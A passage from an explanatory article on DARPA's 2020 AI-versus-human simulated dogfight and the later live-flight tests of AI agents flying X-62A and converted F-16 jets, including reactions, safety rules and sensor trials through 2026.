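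Nobody has identified a specific fault that decided the match. Pope and colleagues describe the flight model, JSBSim, as "generally considered to be very accurate". The more obvious problem was the simplified gun, which made head-on passes more rewarding than they would be with a real cannon, and Falco could benefit from that without a hidden bug.

### What people made of the result

Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke University, was the most critical. In FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*, she called the match "totally AI theater" and said it did not put the Department of Defense at the cutting edge. She suspected that DARPA had chosen dogfighting because it is cool and relatively easy to program. But she considered this kind of development essential and hoped that much harder tests would follow.

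Ian McCulloh, chief data scientist at Accenture Federal Services, told FedScoop that calling the match "AI theater" was an oversimplification. He agreed that it did not prove algorithms were ready to replace pilots, but he expected it to encourage useful research. He and Cummings disagreed mainly about whether a public win over a human was a good way to show what Falco had done.

Heron's Darcey said that the agent "absolutely" had a great advantage and that the company had known it would get perfect state information. He thought this didn't matter because the aim was to show that people in the defence industry and elsewhere should take the technology seriously. He also denied that Heron was trying to replace fighter pilots.

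Price looked for things he could use in his own cockpit. Apart from the head-on shots, he admired how efficiently the agent managed its speed and altitude. Even proficient pilots must devote some attention to this because modern flight controls give them little physical feedback. Price said he was ready to invite AI into the cockpit, perhaps to help him use his weapons. He noted that his F/A-18's computer already overrides control movements that could make the aircraft depart from controlled flight. But he thought it would take considerable work to give a real aircraft data equivalent to the agent's perfect information.

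Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, questioned whether fairness was the right standard. He argued that Falco flew better than the human and also fought differently, taking shots that pilots do not practise and can hardly make. Game developers often slow their programs to human speed to keep a contest fair, but Scharre wrote that "War isn't fair" and that armed forces are likely to welcome superhuman speed and precision.

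This is a good answer to complaints about Falco's reactions, aim and willingness to fly close, but a much weaker one to the complaint about perfect information, which an aircraft at war would not have. Scharre also warned that AI agents are often brittle. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, for example, played badly when the audience picked a poor team of characters for it, and its developers had to modify it whenever the game changed. Those changes were much smaller than the ones a real enemy could make.

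Banger was more positive than many of the commentators. He said it would show "a lack of integrity" to deny that he now trusted the AI's fine control and ability to achieve kills. He would be glad to have an autonomous aircraft take the high-aspect shot for him, and he imagined a wingman that could predict his next move almost every time. He did not expect human fighter pilots to disappear.

His reaction was close to what DARPA had wanted. Javorsek said afterwards that convincing even a couple of pilots that the agent was making smart decisions would count as success, and DARPA quoted him as saying that the AI had beaten the human consistently "in this limited environment". He estimated that even if DARPA had a perfect system that day, putting it into a combat jet such as the F-15 or F-16 would take about ten years, and he thought it was more likely to be used in an uncrewed aircraft.

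## What happened when AI pilots moved to real aircraft?

Within weeks of the match, Javorsek predicted that even a finished system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine also quoted him as saying that an agent flying the whole aircraft was "still quite a ways off", and he expected more advanced autopilots to come first. Defense Secretary Mark Esper made a bolder forecast in September 2020. In *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, he promised that the simulations would lead to "a real-world competition involving full-scale tactical aircraft in 2024".

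DARPA avoided the word "competition" and spoke instead of humans and machines working as a team, but its timetable was tighter than Esper's. According to Breaking Defense's *AI To Fly In Dogfight Tests By 2024* (2020), the agency planned one-on-one dogfights for early 2023, two aircraft against one for that summer, and two against two by the end of the year.

Esper's forecast came true in September 2023, when an AI agent fought a crewed F-16 over California. This was about six months later than DARPA had planned but before Esper's deadline. The fights with more aircraft seem to have been delayed, since DARPA (2026) still described multi-aircraft flights as a future step. By late 2026, AI agents had flown F-16s only as test aircraft with a pilot on board, but Javorsek's ten-year estimate runs until 2030 and could still prove right.

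### The companies after the Trials

Shield AI, an American company that makes AI pilots for military aircraft, bought Heron in the summer of 2021, as Defense Advancement's *Shield AI Acquires AI Fighter Pilot Software Firm* (2021) reported. Brett Darcey, by then Heron's general manager, said the sale gave his team the scale to get its AI pilot onto a next-generation fighter sooner. He was also impressed that Shield AI's system had worked in combat operations without GPS or communications, conditions Falco had never faced.

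Shield AI, EpiSci, PhysicsAI and APL were the four groups whose agents flew a real jet in ACE's first flight tests, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). PhysicsAI had finished fourth in the Trials and EpiSci seventh, so teams evidently didn't need to have placed near the top to take part. APL had run the Trials and written the practice opponents.

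Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division was also an industry partner in ACE (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*), and its agents flew in later tests. DARPA did not say in its announcement whether Shield AI's agent was developed from Falco. The flights therefore tested Falco's general method, in which an agent teaches itself in simulation, more than they tested the program that beat Banger.

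### The first flights, December 2022

DeMay and colleagues describe ACE's original plan as moving from simulation to small drones and then to full-size F-16s. DARPA skipped the drones because the Air Force Test Pilot School had a suitable jet, the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE by then, said the change saved a year or more. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 AI flight tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 1 and 16 December 2022.

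These flights are relevant to Javorsek's worry that Falco might have exploited some quirk of the simulator. An agent that depends on such a quirk should fail when it controls a real aircraft. Hefron reported no major issues, but DARPA quoted him as acknowledging "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

Engineers call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap. Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets* explains that real physics is very hard to simulate, so an AI often does worse with a real machine than it did in training. Dogfighting agents may be especially sensitive to this gap. In Lockheed Martin's tests, tiny differences between computer chips were enough to decide a simulated fight, and a real aircraft will differ from its flight model by far more than that. In April 2024, Hefron still spoke of gaps between simulation and flight, according to Defense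 One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024).

The team dealt with the gap by constantly revising the software. Kohler says they made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Engineers could load a new version while the jet was waiting to take off, and the crew could switch between versions in the air. The agents still trained on the ground, in a simulator updated with data from each flight. A pilot in these tests could face a different agent from one fight to the next, whereas Banger had faced a single fixed policy.

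The December flights did not include a live opponent. The agents fought simulated adversaries with simulated weapons.

### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against F-16s with human pilots. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first tests of their kind. At first the agent only had to defend itself. The team then let it attack, and finally set the two aircraft nose to nose. Two safety pilots in the X-62A could switch the agent off, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

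The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their closing speed rather than the speed of each jet. At that rate, jets 2,000 feet apart would collide in just over a second.

Accounts differ on whether the 21 test flights included these dogfights. Defense One counts 21 flights in total from December 2022 to September 2023, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 before the dogfights began. Defense One's account is more likely to be correct because it matches the Test Pilot School's own release.

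The 2023 fights removed several of the handicaps that Banger had in 2020. The human pilot flew his own jet, with his normal view and the physical cues that a simulator lacks. Unlike Banger, he also had to endure the forces of his turns. This helped the agent less than it might have in an uncrewed aircraft, because the agent's jet carried two people who had to endure its turns too.

### Safety rules that Falco could ignore

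The 2020 agents had no training in the rules that pilots follow in practice fights, according to Warrior Maven, which cites a DARPA video. Following those rules was the main point of the X-62A test. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, told reporters that trust in ACE meant "compliance with these well-codified norms". An agent had to achieve its objective in the fight while staying within the norms. He cited dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades as the reason for this caution.

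The agents learned the training rules in simulation, and Valpiani said live fights began only when the simulated ones were routinely safe. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the agents followed all the rules in the air.

This probably took away much of what had made Falco so dangerous, because the rules forbid its favourite head-on gunshots. Distance mattered too. Under the damage formula used in the Trials, a perfectly aimed head-on pass has done only

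((3000 − 2000)/2500)² = 16 per cent

of its total damage by the time the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart, the closest they came in the 2023 tests. Falco usually kept shooting to a much shorter range. If it had been forced to turn away at 2,000 feet, it would have needed about six such passes to do the damage of one.

Hefron said the team also added a limit before the live flights to keep the AI from overloading the aircraft's structure. Earlier simulations, in which the AI consistently beat human pilots, had no such limit, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. This is hard to reconcile with the magazine's 2020 report that Falco never pulled more g than a real F-16 can. Hefron may have meant other simulations, or finer limits, such as how sharply an aircraft can safely roll during a hard turn.

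The Test Pilot School has continued to work on safeguards. In April 2026 it tested rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users (Kohler, 2026, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Such rules could matter a lot for agents that fly as close to other aircraft as Falco did.

### Who won?

The Air Force and DARPA did not release a score for the 2023 dogfights. Hefron told reporters that the win-loss ratio was a matter of national security and that the dogfights were meant to show that such tests could be done safely.

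Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024. He pressed a button to start the agent in each of ten or a dozen set-ups. Otherwise, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the U.S. Air Force. Their opponent was an F-16 pilot with two or three thousand hours of experience, much like Banger. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024), Kendall called the result "roughly an even fight" and said the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. He also said the technology was "not quite ready yet".

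Copp (2024), in the Associated Press article *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, went further and reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots in the air. Copp does not name a source for this or say how many fights the AI won. The claim is compatible with Kendall's remark, since he saw three versions in one flight and the team had tested others.

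An even fight is a much weaker result than 5–0. Kendall probably did not understate the agents' performance, since he was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 AI-controlled aircraft. His description suggests that part of Falco's margin came from the conditions of the Trials. But he watched a dozen set-ups from the cockpit, not a controlled comparison, and no published data separates the effect of the safety rules from the effects of the real aircraft or the different agents.

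Chinese military researchers reported that an AI-controlled drone beat a remotely piloted one in live flight in about 90 seconds, according to Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*. Both aircraft were small and the human flew his from the ground, so the result is weak evidence of how an AI would do against a pilot in a fighter.

### Missiles and real sensors

The Trials allowed only guns. The agents on Kendall's flight manoeuvred for a shot with either a gun or a short-range missile, though neither aircraft fired live weapons. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that one of its agents had flown the X-62A through manoeuvres to evade missiles (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*, 2026). These tests extend the agents' flying to missile combat, but they do not address the decision to fire, which the Trials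 also avoided by giving Falco no trigger.

Kendall told Copp that he would trust the AI with that decision, but added that humans would always oversee the use of weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned against leaving life-and-death decisions to "sensors and software".

The most serious objection to the 2020 match, that the AI had perfect information, took longer to address. The April 2024 announcements contained no explanation of how the agent in the X-62A got its opponent's position. The first clear test on real sensor data came in April 2026, in a programme called HAVE HEAT. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that finds and tracks other aircraft by their heat. An AI agent used the pod's data to steer towards a target.

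The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (4 August 2026). The target was a crewed T-38, a small training jet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* describes the use of live sensor data instead of simulated data as the main advance.

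Using an infrared sensor was a step beyond the Trials, which provided exact data. The sensor gives a good direction to the target, but it does not measure distance directly as radar does, and it can lose track of the target.

An intercept, however, is much easier than a dogfight. The aircraft has to reach a target, whereas Falco had to hold its aim on an opponent that was turning hard and shooting back. The tests show that an agent can fly on imperfect data, but not that it could aim as well as Falco did. The Test Pilot School plans to add a radar, more computing power and modern data links to the X-62A next.

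### Fleet F-16s and combat beyond visual range

The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, which limits how many agents the Air Force can test and how quickly. A project called VENOM, which began under ACE, converts ordinary F-16s. Its engineers left the jet's core software unchanged and added equipment that lets an agent fly the jet and control its sensors. The pilot can switch between human and AI control in the cockpit.

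The first of these F-16s flew two years after the modifications began, according to D'Urso (2026) in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reported that pilots started check flights at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026 and that an agent took control about a month later. This is the closest anyone has come to what Javorsek had in mind in 2020, but the converted jets are still test aircraft, and the pilots on board monitor the agent throughout. DARPA's announcement covers control of the aircraft and includes no results from fights.

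DARPA plans to use the VENOM jets in a successor to ACE called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which covers combat beyond visual range and combat involving several aircraft at once. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* (September 2026) describes mock dogfights between AI-controlled fighters as routine and longer-range combat as the next step. Kendall said in 2024 that the uncrewed aircraft the Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters are also meant mainly for longer-range attacks.

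Fighting at long range removes most of the simplifications that helped Falco. The enemy's position may be known only roughly, a missile can take a long time to arrive, and each agent has to coordinate with others, which Falco could not do. Valpiani, who had moved to DARPA to manage AIR, acknowledged in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how well AI would perform in such combat and how far people could trust it.

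In October 2026, InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* reported that the Air Force Test Pilot School had received more than 30 proposals for X-62A flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, and had planned to choose three.
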